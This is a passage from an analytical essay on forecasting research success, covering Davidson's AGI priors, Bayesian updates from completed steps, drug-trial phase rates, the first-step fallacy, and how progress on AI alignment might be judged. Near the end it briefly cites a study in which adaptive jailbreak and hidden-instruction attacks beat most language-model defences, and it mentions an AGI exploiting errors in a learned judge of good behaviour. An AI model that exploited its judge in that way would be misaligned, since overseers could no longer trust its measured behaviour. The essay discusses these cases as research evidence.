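The other inputs mattered less. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000, around when enough computation to run a human brain became affordable, raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12%. Defining trials by growth in research effort raised the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and defining them by growth in computation raised it to 15%, because both were growing fast and would produce many trials before 2036. Davidson averaged over several versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and settled on about 8%. Plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%.

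### Where the first-trial probability came from

The result depends mainly on the first-trial probability, so Davidson still had to deal with the reference-class problem. The report uses four classes and derives a rough figure or limit from each.

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | First-trial probability per year | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | Cautiously, a 25% chance of success within 100 years; optimistically, 50% within 50 years | About 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
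| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | There were about ten, and fewer than 0.5 should arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | There may have been two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Each year, mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 of those still open | About 1/170 | Least |

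The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. The technologies in the first row resemble AGI more closely, but Davidson had only 11 examples of them. Reichenbach's advice is hard to follow here because the class with reliable statistics seems the least relevant. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from the figures by a factor of three or more, but hoped that the arguments together would still narrow the range. The resulting range was 1/1000 to 1/100.

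The second row is a check on the method. If the reasoning that gives AGI a respectable chance also gives nine other technologies one, it may imply more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. The same check applies to alignment. Someone who gives thirty research programmes a 10% chance each expects three of them to solve the problem. If that seems absurd, 10% is too high for most of them.

### The missing failures

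The 11 technologies in the first class, all successes, took a median of 75 years to develop. People remember successes, so lists of this kind leave out technologies that researchers worked on for decades and never achieved.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much failed efforts missing from the list could matter. If the 11 examples are typical, about half of such efforts succeed within 75 years, which with one virtual success gives a first-trial probability of 1/76. If the list omits one failed effort for each one it includes, only a quarter succeeded in that time, and the probability falls to 1/226. If it omits nine for each, the probability is about 1/1,400. The same list is therefore consistent with probabilities that differ almost twentyfold.

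Davidson acknowledged the selection and tried to allow for it in the cautious estimate of 1/300, but the size of the allowance was a guess because nobody had counted the failures. Reviewers of the report suggested other classes in which failure is more common, such as hard business problems and very old ambitions like immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply. These lists also depend on what people remember, and people may leave out old ambitions that somebody has since achieved, such as flying to the Moon.

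### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

A LessWrong commenter, responding to a copy of Epoch AI's explainer, objected to treating attempts at an invention as equal trials. The commenter argued that the first attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of success, and that later ones have little more until the prerequisites are in place, after which success quickly becomes almost inevitable. For example, thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on the electric light bulb for centuries without producing one. The commenter therefore considered it meaningless to speak of a "first trial" whose probability of success also applies to every later trial.

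Another commenter replied that plenty of invention is trial and error, citing Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials in search of a filament that would last. Any of those tests might have been the one that worked. The first commenter agreed about the filaments, but pointed out that Edison's tests were a short period of work that came after inventors had been making incandescent bulbs for decades.

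Davidson had anticipated part of the objection by building models in which researchers must reach several goals in sequence. In these models, the annual chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, it was within a factor of two of the simple model's. The results are close because Davidson didn't assume how many steps remain in the sequential models. Once enough time has passed that researchers might have finished all but one step, there is a fair chance that they will finish the last one within the next year.

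This answer is good enough for the person who went into isolation in 1956, but it is less useful to an observer of programmes A and B, who knows that A's researchers have finished two of four steps and B's have finished none. Davidson deliberately excluded such evidence and admitted that this made the near-term estimates too high, because the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Epoch AI also advises against using the method when someone knows what fraction of the work is complete. The method gives a prior for a programme about which almost nothing is known, and the observer then has to update it on the progress of each step.

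### Testing Worley's prior

Worley gave mindful techniques the same prior as any other class of techniques, treating that prior as a fixed number. But people don't know how often classes of alignment techniques succeed, and the classes that others have already tried are evidence about that rate.

Davidson's formula can show how strong this evidence is if we count each class of techniques as one trial. The formula comes from the beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a / (a + b). Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b. Laplace's rule starts with a and b both at 1.

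Suppose an observer starts with a = 1 and b = 19, which gives any class of techniques a 1/20 chance, or 5%. Ten classes then get a serious try and fail. This raises b to 29, and the expected chance for an eleventh, untried class falls to 1/30, or 3.3%. The estimate falls without any evidence specific to the eleventh class, because the observer has learned that classes of alignment techniques work less often than they thought.

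So an untried class should not keep the old prior, but it can still be the best option, because its 3.3% chance is better than the chances of the ten that failed. The same is true when the evidence against the tried classes is not conclusive. Suppose one tried class had a 5% prior, and the evidence against it is ten times as likely if the class will fail as if it will succeed. Its chance falls to about 0.5%, while the chance for an untried class falls only from 5% to 4.8%.

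How far the untried class should fall depends on how unsure the observer was about the general rate:

| Virtual successes | Chance for an untried class before any failures | After two failed classes | After ten failed classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (very unsure of the rate) | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| 10 (fairly sure of the rate) | 5% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

Worley's draft argued against only two kinds of method, behavioural and algorithmic. With one virtual success, the failure of both would lower the prior for philosophical methods by about a tenth. The correction is even smaller if the prior started low. Ten failed classes reduce a prior of 1 in 100 only to 1 in 110. An observer who was already pessimistic about every class can therefore treat the prior as fixed, as Worley did, with little error.

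The calculation assumes that the classes share only an unknown success rate. But the reasons one class fails may also apply to another. Goodhart's curse, which is Worley's objection to behavioural methods, also counts against philosophical methods if researchers need some measure of whether an AGI's values are good, and the AGI or its designers optimise for that measure. The argument from symbolic AI applies less readily, since a philosophical method might not need complex hand-written programs. When setting the prior for an untried class, asking which of these reasons apply to it is more useful than counting how many other classes have failed.

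An untried class may also differ from the classes used to calculate the success rate. Researchers tend to start with whatever looks most promising, so the classes they leave alone tend to be worse than average. Techniques that people have tried also exist, whereas Cousin_it doubted that there were any that depend on an AI having a mind. To use invented figures again, if only a quarter of the classes described in general terms ever yield a usable method, and 5% of those succeed, then a class that is still only a description should start at about 1.3%. The appropriate prior also depends on the evidence for mindful techniques that Worley mentioned but did not present.

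### Redrawing the classes

The count of ten failed classes depends on how the methods are grouped. Another observer might sort the same methods into two classes, those that work on behaviour and those that work on algorithms. After two failures instead of ten, the chance for an untried class is 1/22, or 4.5%. A third observer might split each of the original ten classes into five, count fifty failures, and get 1/70, or 1.4%. All three observers started with the same 5% prior and know the same facts, but the highest estimate is about three times the lowest.

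Davidson found the same problem with the length of a trial, and the same remedy works here. The first-trial probability has to change with the size of a trial so that the prior for a fixed amount of effort stays the same. The original prior gave a 34% chance that at least one of the ten classes would work. To keep that figure with fifty narrow classes, the observer must lower the first-trial probability from 1/20 to 1/96. After fifty failures, the next narrow class has a 1/146 chance of working. The untried class also splits into five narrow ones, and the chance that at least one of them works is 5/150, or 3.3%, as before.

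The remedy fixes the arithmetic, but the observer must still decide how large the untried class is compared with the others. This is hard to judge when nobody has explored the class. Work on an AGI's epistemology, ontology and axiology, for example, could be one idea or three large fields. If mindful techniques are as varied as five of the original classes, their combined chance after the ten failures is 15% rather than 3.3%.

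The lines between classes also determine which results count as evidence for each one. If cousin_it was right about the papers by de Blanc and Armstrong, they belong to a class that also contains ordinary mathematical work on AI. The mindful class then loses the only examples that Worley's post gave, and its prior has to come from classes of ideas for which nobody has produced a technique.

An estimator can limit the effect of how the techniques are divided by fixing the classes before looking at their results and repeating the calculation with at least one other reasonable division. If mindful techniques rank ahead under one division and behind under another, the ranking depends on the division, so the prior cannot settle it.

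### Placing alignment on a scale of difficulty

Another way to use past cases is to ask how much work they took. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard AI alignment might be, labelled trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open mathematical question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In 2026 Roger Dearnaley, a writer on AI safety, tried to place alignment on this scale by estimating how many person-years each problem took.

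| Problem | Person-years | Period | Work included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 1700–1900 | Only people who worked mainly on safety |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 | All the rocket work that led to the Moon landings |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | The past 55 years | Mathematicians' work on the problem |
| AI alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | Since 2001 | Safety and alignment research, with some theory of how AI systems learn |

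Dearnaley got these figures by asking language models for rough estimates. Anthropic's Claude estimated the first three, and both Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT estimated the fourth. The two models' estimates for alignment differed. In one case Claude estimated 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and ChatGPT estimated 12,000 to 26,000, and Dearnaley could not find a clear reason for the gap. The range in the table runs from the lowest figure either model gave to the highest.

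Dearnaley then looked at how far the other fields had come after as much work as alignment has had. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had the safety valve and much of thermodynamics but most of the detailed work was still to be done. By 27,000 person-years, in the late 1890s or soon after 1900, it was finished or nearly finished. Rocketry reached the same two totals in 1945, when the most advanced rocket was the German V-2, and in 1954, when the US had a somewhat better version of the V-2 and NASA did not yet exist. Dearnaley judged that alignment was less advanced than steam-engine safety and more advanced than rocketry after similar amounts of work, and so probably needs a total amount of work between theirs.

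Dearnaley also guessed that researchers have done 10–20% of the work. If the effort so far is about 10,000 person-years, roughly the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000. Using the full range of effort, the total would be 18,000 to 270,000. The lower end is within the range for steam-engine safety, and the upper end is less than a tenth of the figure for Apollo.

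The comparison has weaknesses besides the source of the figures. Dearnaley's steam-engine count covers only safety work, while the rocketry count covers all work, which partly explains why Apollo looks harder. Boiler inspectors, who mostly applied rules that others had developed, account for about two-thirds of the steam-engine total. Without them the total is 5,000 to 10,000 person-years, and alignment may already have had more than that. Steam engines and Apollo are also famous successes, so they can suggest how much work a solvable problem takes but not how likely alignment is to be solvable.

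The placement on the scale depends more on Dearnaley's judgement of progress than on the person-years. Dearnaley based that judgement on a detailed survey of the field, which found that some older worries do not apply to language models. One such worry, close to the problem de Blanc studied, was that an AI might develop concepts with no human counterpart. Language models learn from human text and handle human concepts fluently. If this is progress, much of it came from a change in how companies build AI rather than from years of alignment work, so a different kind of AI could bring the problem back.

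Even on these fairly hopeful figures, Dearnaley thought the field would very likely not finish in time, assuming that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might be 5 to 20 years away. Dearnaley recommended more than doubling the field's rate of growth.

### What the P versus NP comparison requires

P versus NP may not need much more work than steam-engine safety did. Dearnaley guessed how much of the problem mathematicians have solved, and from that put the total work at 6,000 to 60,000 person-years. The problem is harder in another way, because it seems to need new ideas that only a few people are equipped to look for. Governments could hire 100,000 engineers to reach the Moon, but they can't get these ideas that way.

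According to Dearnaley, someone who puts alignment in this category has to believe that much of today's alignment research will not help with superintelligence, or will even mislead people who try to apply it. They must also believe that success requires an abstract advance that very few researchers are pursuing, or that nobody has thought of yet. On that view, most of the person-years in the table were spent on a different problem, and the true fraction of the work completed could be close to zero.

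Dearnaley found this somewhat implausible. Safety work in most fields adds precautions and fixes faults until the result is safe enough, and it rarely depends on a single discovery, though cryptography may be an exception. Dearnaley also doubted that controlling a superintelligence requires methods too clever for it to understand. People can know exactly how hormones such as oxytocin attach them to their families and still be content to stay attached. This shows at most that a simple, well-understood motive can hold in some intelligent beings. It is weak evidence about AI systems that people have not built, whose motives would come from a different process. Dearnaley agreed that the idea was far from a tested method.

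In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger agrees that most current language models are fairly well aligned but is more worried about systems that are smarter than the people overseeing them. In *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Hubinger calls overseeing such systems the crucial problem and says that nobody has yet seen how well existing methods will handle it. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, says in the same article that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models aren't really superhuman.

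Hubinger and Dearnaley therefore agree on much of the evidence but differ on how far it applies. A figure like 10–20% makes sense if aligning today's models and aligning superhuman ones belong to the same class of problem, because success with the first is then progress on the second. Otherwise, the years of work on current models are little evidence of how much remains. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* took the first view, arguing that researchers do have evidence about the difficult parts. The commenter wrote that the way companies built today's systems has already shown that intelligence need not take the form of ruthless optimisation. That evidence comes from systems at the present level, and Hubinger thinks nobody has tested whether it also holds for more capable ones.

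## What a completed step says about the rest

How much a finished step should raise the estimate for a whole programme depends on how likely the step seemed beforehand. A programme cannot succeed without its required steps, so if it succeeds, the probability that researchers completed any one of them is 1. Putting that into Bayes' rule leaves

P(success | step) = P(success) / P(step)

Finishing a step multiplies the programme's estimated chance of success by 1 / P(step), where P(step) is the chance the step was given beforehand. Finishing a step that had a one in ten chance makes overall success ten times as likely, while finishing one that everyone thought certain changes nothing.

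Take a programme with four independent steps, whose chances are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Its overall chance is 0.8%. Finishing any one of the steps has the following effect:

| Step finished | Chance beforehand | Update factor | Overall chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1% |
| Second | 0.5 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Third | 0.2 | 5 | 4% |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 10 | 8% |

The number of finished steps is a poor guide to how far a programme has come. In this example, a programme that has finished half its steps has a 2% overall chance of success if those were the two easiest, and a 40% chance if they were the two hardest.

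Programme A, from the start of this discussion, has also completed two of its four steps. If the observer estimated a 1% chance of success before learning this, and each step had an independent 32% chance, A now has a 10% chance and B still has 1%. If the observer already knew about the two steps, the 1% estimate includes them, and raising it would count them twice.

The formula also holds when steps share a cause. In the earlier example of a research problem that might or might not be tractable, each of four steps had a 27% chance and the whole programme had 6.7%. Finishing one step raises the programme's chance to 25%. That figure needs no further increase for the other three steps now looking easier, because the 6.7% already allowed for that effect. Someone who had wrongly multiplied the four separate chances and got 0.5% should correct the total to 6.7% before updating it. The shared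 cause does make the next update smaller. After one success, the second step has a 43% chance, so finishing it multiplies the estimate by only 2.3, compared with 3.7 for the first step.

All this requires an honest estimate of how likely the step was to succeed, and people rarely have one. Once a step is finished, it can look as if it was always going to work, which makes the update too small. Supporters of a programme may make the opposite mistake and remember the step as harder than anyone thought it was at the time. Writing down a probability for each step in advance, with a date attached, prevents both mistakes.

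### Partial progress and doubtful reports

Most news about a research programme is less clear-cut than a finished step. It might be a prototype that works on small problems, or a proof of a special case. For any such evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

update factor = P(E | success) / P(E)

Suppose 60% of the programmes that eventually succeed have a working prototype after three years, and 20% of all programmes do. A prototype at that point then triples a programme's estimated chance of success. If half of all programmes had one by then, it would raise the estimate by only a fifth.

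Observing a result E multiplies the estimated chance of success by P(E | success) / P(E). Since P(E | success) is at most 1, this factor can't exceed 1 / P(E). If half of all programmes produce a certain kind of result, that result can at most double the estimate, however impressive it looks. The factor can also be less than 1. For example, if programmes that take a shortcut get early demonstrations more often, but the shortcut usually blocks a later step, an early demonstration can lower the estimate.

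Observers usually learn that researchers have reported a step as finished, which is weaker evidence than knowing that it is finished. Suppose a required step has a 0.2 chance of success, and researchers who complete it report success 90% of the time. If 10% of those who fail also report success, the probability of a report is 0.18 + 0.08, or 0.26. A report then multiplies the programme's chance of success by 0.9 / 0.26, or about 3.5, compared with 5 if the step were known to be complete. If half of those who fail report success, the factor drops to about 1.6.

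### What each phase of a drug trial adds

Drug development is one of the few fields that record how often each step succeeds. A new drug goes through three phases of trials in people and then a review by a regulator. Phase I has traditionally tested mainly for safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in larger trials. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), a white paper from a company that sells data on drug development, gives success rates for each stage across 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each covering one drug for one disease. Multiplying the rates for the remaining stages gives the chance of approval before and after each stage.

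| Stage | Share that pass | Chance of approval before the stage | Chance after passing it | Update factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 2.1 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 14.1% | 50.5% | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 50.5% | 91.8% | 1.8 |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.1 |

Passing Phase II multiplies a drug's chance of success by the largest factor because the smallest share of drugs pass it. Passing Phase III adds slightly more percentage points, 41 compared with 36 for Phase II, but only because the chance is already much higher when Phase III begins.

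The formula can mislead someone who changes one number and leaves the others alone. According to Citeline, the share of drugs passing Phase I fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in recent years. Companies now enrol more patients in Phase I and look for early signs of effectiveness, so they can stop weak drugs sooner. Passing a harder test should be stronger evidence for a drug. A 2014 benchmark put the overall chance of approval at 10.4%, and dividing that by a pass rate of 40% would give a drug that passes Phase I a 26% chance, but the figure in the table is 14%.

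The calculation goes wrong because the overall chance also fell. If companies had only moved failures from later trials to earlier ones, the pass rates for Phases II and III would have risen, but both declined. Citeline suggests that companies have already taken the easier targets and may be taking more risks on diseases such as Alzheimer's. More of the work is also on cancer, where a drug entering Phase I has only a 4.7% chance of success. A low pass rate makes a pass more impressive only if the cause is a more demanding test rather than weaker candidates.

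By contrast, one step has become easier to pass for programmes that use AI to find or design drugs. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives a Phase I success rate of 75% for such programmes at smaller companies over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. In Phase II the two groups do about equally well. Too few have finished Phase III to compare.

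If the two groups also succeed at the same rate in the later stages, and Citeline's rates apply to both, an AI-enabled drug starts with a 10.6% chance of approval and an average drug with 6.7%. After passing Phase I, each has a 14.1% chance. An investor therefore learns less from the AI-enabled drug's passing, because its chance was higher to begin with. Roland warns that the group of AI-enabled drugs is small, and success rates for the industry as a whole have not changed from the year before.

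All of these rates can be disputed. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that earlier estimates came from fairly small, possibly unrepresentative samples in databases curated by the industry. They used 406,038 trial records covering more than 21,000 compounds. *Need for NAMs* (2026) collected failure rates since 1963 from 25 publications, with samples of 58 to 21,143 drugs.

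The success rate also depends on what counts as one programme. About 4 in 100 programmes that begin laboratory and animal testing lead to a licensed drug, according to *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* (2019). But when one company's drug does well against a new biological target, others quickly develop drugs against the same target, and several may reach the market. Counted by target, the success rate may be only about 2 in 100. The lower rate is the better comparison for a research programme built on an untried idea, because such a programme is more like the first drug against a new target than a later drug against a proven one.

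### Early tests that predict poorly

Drugs reach Phase I only after doing well in laboratory and animal tests, yet more than nine in ten then fail. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026), a review of newer laboratory methods, attributes about 75% of the cost of developing drugs to candidates that looked promising in those tests and failed in people. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, although laboratories can now test far more candidates.

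Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They modelled drug development as a search for rare successes using tests whose results correlate imperfectly with what happens in patients. They called this correlation predictive validity. In their model, raising it by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

A test's quality matters a great deal when successes are rare. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 would work in patients, and a laboratory test passes 80% of those that would work and 60% of those that would not. A candidate that passes has a 1.3% chance of working, barely above the original 1%, so a company must run about 75 trials in people for each drug that works. If the test passes only 10% of the bad candidates, the chance after a pass is 7.5% and the company needs about 13 trials. Running ten times as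 many candidates through the weaker test produces ten times as many passes, but each still has a 1.3% chance.

Scannell and Bosley also suggested why poor tests might accumulate. A test that predicts well leads to good treatments, after which researchers have less reason to keep working on that disease. The diseases still being researched are then more often the ones without a good test. This part of their paper is a hypothesis, but the same thing could happen in any field where researchers move on from problems they have solved.

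In a research programme, a result on small problems or simple systems plays the role of a laboratory test. Hubinger's worry about today's alignment methods is partly about predictive validity, since success at aligning current models may correlate only weakly with success at aligning superhuman ones. If so, a method's success on current models should only slightly raise our confidence that it will work on superhuman ones, and the same would be true of each method if a hundred succeeded.

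### The first-step fallacy

In the 1950s and 1960s, AI researchers repeatedly took an early success as a sign that the goal was near. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating early success as assurance of final success. By his account, machine translation researchers made a lot of progress in the first year, and many came to feel that a working system was close. But the problems they had solved, he wrote, were "indeed many but just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

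In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the whole field followed this pattern, quoting Bar-Hillel's account and adding other cases. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The program he then wrote with two colleagues lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Another program proved elementary theorems in geometry. Its designer wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine had done so by 1963.

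Two leading researchers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree could claim "tangible progress" towards a flight to the Moon.

The update factor distinguishes two faults in the tree-climber's claim. The first is that climbing a tree is easy, so its factor would be close to 1 even if it were a required step. The second is that it isn't a required step. Civilisations that reach the Moon are no more likely to have contained tree-climbers than those that don't, so the factor is exactly 1. A mechanical dictionary for translation might have had either fault, and in 1954 nobody could tell which.

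An early success does raise the estimate if the step was both required and uncertain. The fallacy is raising it too far. In the four-step example, finishing the first step multiplied the overall chance of success by 1.25, but the chance of failure was still 99%.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argued that Dreyfus had given no reason to think researchers were deluded in using success in a limited area as a guide to how to proceed. He also objected that Dreyfus treated every difficulty as a sign of failure, when "the purpose of the experiments was to find the obstacles and difficulties". Papert compared AI with aviation. At the beginning of the twentieth century, inventors built whole aeroplanes and tried to fly them. Later, a metallurgist could make an important contribution without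 being able to build an aeroplane, and an outsider who looked only for finished aeroplanes would mistake this progress for stagnation.

Papert also objected to measuring progress by performance alone. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, which would not have impressed anyone who cared only about duration. It mattered because they had given up trying to make an aircraft that was stable by itself and had built one that the pilot could control. To judge the update factor, the observer has to include such details in the description of the evidence. Many doomed flying machines might have stayed up for twelve seconds, but few would have done it with a workable method of control. Only someone with technical knowledge can tell which details matter, and Papert thought that Dreyfus lacked it.

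Papert also replied more directly to Dreyfus, who had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He arranged for Dreyfus to play one written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program won easily.

Neither side turned out to be completely right. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, which Dreyfus had thought could not work for chess because the number of possible continuations grows too fast. Papert had asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, and more powerful computers did. The weak chess programs of the 1950s were early steps in an approach that eventually succeeded.

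Good translation systems came after researchers had largely replaced dictionaries and hand-written grammar with programs trained on large amounts of text. Bar-Hillel was right that the early successes did not show that their approach was close to succeeding. Dreyfus went further, claiming that major advances in areas like these would need a different kind of computer, of which the human brain was the only known example. He was wrong, since both later successes came on digital computers.

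An observer in 1965 could have avoided both errors by separately estimating the chance that anyone would eventually reach the goal and the chance that the existing programme would. Early results with mechanical dictionaries were mostly evidence about the existing programme, and the disappointing results that followed were only weak evidence about whether anyone would eventually succeed.

### Easy steps first, or the doubtful one?

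Bar-Hillel's observation about translation is likely to hold for research in general. People start with problems they can see how to solve, partly because results attract funding and more researchers. The steps a programme has finished are therefore likely to have had high chances of success and small update factors. An observer who knows only that two of four steps are complete should guess that they were the easy ones. In the four-step example, this puts the overall chance of success nearer 2% than 40%.

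Doing the easy steps first can also waste money. Suppose a programme has two required steps that cost 10 each, one with a 0.9 chance and one with a 0.1 chance, and researchers stop if the first one they try fails. The order makes no difference to the chance of success, which is 9% either way, but it changes the expected cost:

- Easy step first: 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19
- Doubtful step first: 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 11

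Researchers who begin with the easy step usually complete it and then fail at the doubtful one, having paid for both. If they begin with the doubtful step, they have usually spent 10 when they find out that it fails.

When costs differ, the cheapest order is to start with the step that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of failure and work upwards. The easy step above has a ratio of 10 / 0.1, or 100, and the doubtful one 10 / 0.9, or about 11. If the doubtful step cost more than 90, its ratio would exceed 100 and the easy step should come first. Drug companies have a similar reason to leave Phase III until late, because although nearly half of drugs fail it, it is very expensive. Citeline advises them to find out as early as possible which drugs to drop, and to celebrate an early decision to stop as they would a new approval.

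The rule assumes that researchers can attempt the steps in any order and that the steps are independent, but often neither is true. Researchers can't test a method for overseeing superhuman AI on a superhuman AI until one exists, and completing an easy step may be the only way to learn what the doubtful one involves. A cheap experiment that shows whether the doubtful step is possible may be worth doing before attempting either.

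A programme that sensibly starts with its doubtful step will usually go years without finishing a step, while a rival that starts with its easy steps can finish several in that time. Counting finished steps therefore favours the rival, even though its plan is worse.

### Is the discovery of adversarial examples a step?

Cousin_it relied on a comparison of this kind in a 2018 argument, taking adversarial examples as the sign of progress on mindless AI. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had described them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using changes to images too small for people to notice. They had discovered a problem, which is not obviously a reason to be more hopeful.

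How a completed step should change an observer's estimate of the programme's success depends on what the observer expected. For example, a programme might have a 4% chance of success if its systems have no hidden flaw. If there is a flaw, researchers have an even chance of finding it. If they find it, the programme has a 2% chance of success, because they might fix it. If they don't, the programme fails. Three observers who agree on all this but differ on how likely a flaw is will revise their estimates differently when researchers find one.

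| Observer's probability that there is a flaw | Chance of success before the discovery | Chance afterwards | Update factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 2% | 2 |
| 70% | 1.9% | 2% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2% | 0.54 |

Finding out what is wrong doubles the chance of success for someone who was already sure that something was, but it is a setback for someone who thought the systems were sound. Papert's point that experiments are meant to find obstacles is therefore a good defence of a programme against people who already expected obstacles, but a poor one against people who had been told there were none.

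Worley already expected methods for mindless AI to fail, so on this reasoning the discovery should have made Worley a little more hopeful about them. But adversarial examples also support one of Worley's reasons for pessimism. An attacker makes one by searching for an input that the trained system scores highly but a person would not. This is Goodhart's curse, with the system's score as the measure. If people train an AGI to satisfy a learned judge of good behaviour, it might find similar errors in the judge.

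Finding the problem is also a much smaller achievement than solving it, and by 2025 researchers had not solved it. The best systems correctly identify nearly all the images in a standard set of small images. When an attacker could alter each image slightly, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached a then-record accuracy of about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Javier Rando and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that progress had been slow even on simple problems like this one. They thought the field's newer problems, which concern large language models, were harder to define and to solve, and that it was even harder to tell whether a defence works.

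The last difficulty affects how much a report of progress is worth. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 recent defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into breaking their rules or obeying hidden instructions. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. If ineffective defences produce favourable reports about as often as effective ones, a new favourable report has an update factor close to 1, and an observer should wait to update until determined attackers have tried to break the defence.

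Cousin_it claimed only that researchers had made progress in understanding, and the discovery supports that. Researchers can now produce the failure at will and measure it, which they need to do in order to fix it. It is less clear that this progress is specific to mindless methods. If an AGI with a mind would also have to withstand inputs designed to mislead it, robustness is a required step for both classes. Completing that step would divide both chances of success by the same P(step), leaving their ratio unchanged.

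Even if the whole benefit goes to mindless methods, comparing steps is not enough to rank two programmes without some idea of each one's initial chance of success. The figures invented earlier to illustrate Worley's argument gave mindless methods one chance in a thousand and mindful ones one in a hundred. Mindless methods would need progress with a combined update factor of ten to draw level, such as completing a required step that had only a 10% chance of success. A lasting solution to adversarial examples might have been surprising enough. The discovery of adversarial examples only doubled the chance in the table above, even for the observer who was certain of a flaw.

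## What a lack of progress says when effort differs

Cousin_it also counted the lack of advances on mindful AI against it. Whether that was fair depends on how many people had looked for such advances. An idea that nobody has worked on will have no results, whether or not it would have succeeded.

Suppose 1,000 researcher-years of work produce a visible advance in 70% of the classes of techniques that will succeed, and in 30% of those that will fail. The lack of an advance after that much work multiplies a class's odds of success by 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Now suppose five researcher-years produce an advance in 2% of the classes that will succeed and 1% of those that will fail. The lack of an advance after five researcher-years multiplies the odds by 0.98 / 0.99, which leaves them almost unchanged.

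To use a lack of progress as evidence, an observer needs some idea of how much work success would take. For many research problems, nobody knows this even to the nearest power of ten.

### Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model for such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, written for the Global Priorities Project. In the model, people solve a problem of difficulty D once they have spent D units of resources on it, and gain nothing before then. Someone who has no idea of D's order of magnitude should think it about as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. As a rough test of this ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggested checking that the person gives no tenfold range more than a 30% chance of containing D.

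If D lies somewhere between x and y, and its probability is even on a logarithmic scale, then

chance of success by the time z units are spent = log(z / x) / log(y / x)

Suppose a problem's difficulty, D, is between 10 and 1,000,000 units. That range covers five powers of ten, and D has a 20% chance of falling in each. Doubling the resources covers 0.30 of a power of ten, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30. If researchers have spent 10 units, the next doubling has a 6% chance of success (0.30 / 5).

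If they have spent 1,000 units without success, they have ruled out two of the five powers of ten. The other three now share all the probability, so the next doubling has a 0.30 / 3, or 10%, chance. But that doubling costs 1,000 units, while the earlier one cost 10. The chance that one extra unit will solve the problem is about

1 / (z × ln(y / z))

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is 0.87% after 10 units and 0.014% after 1,000, so each extra unit is worth about 60 times less.

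The rise from 6% to 10% offers little reassurance, because it comes from assuming that the problem cannot need more than 1,000,000 units, so that each failure brings researchers closer to a certain solution. Cotton-Barratt also described a version with no upper limit, in which D follows a Pareto distribution. An extra unit then has a chance of success of about α / z, where α is higher for easier problems, and every doubling of effort has the same chance. With α at 0.09, each doubling has a 6% chance, however long researchers have been failing. In both versions, the value of an extra unit is roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent.

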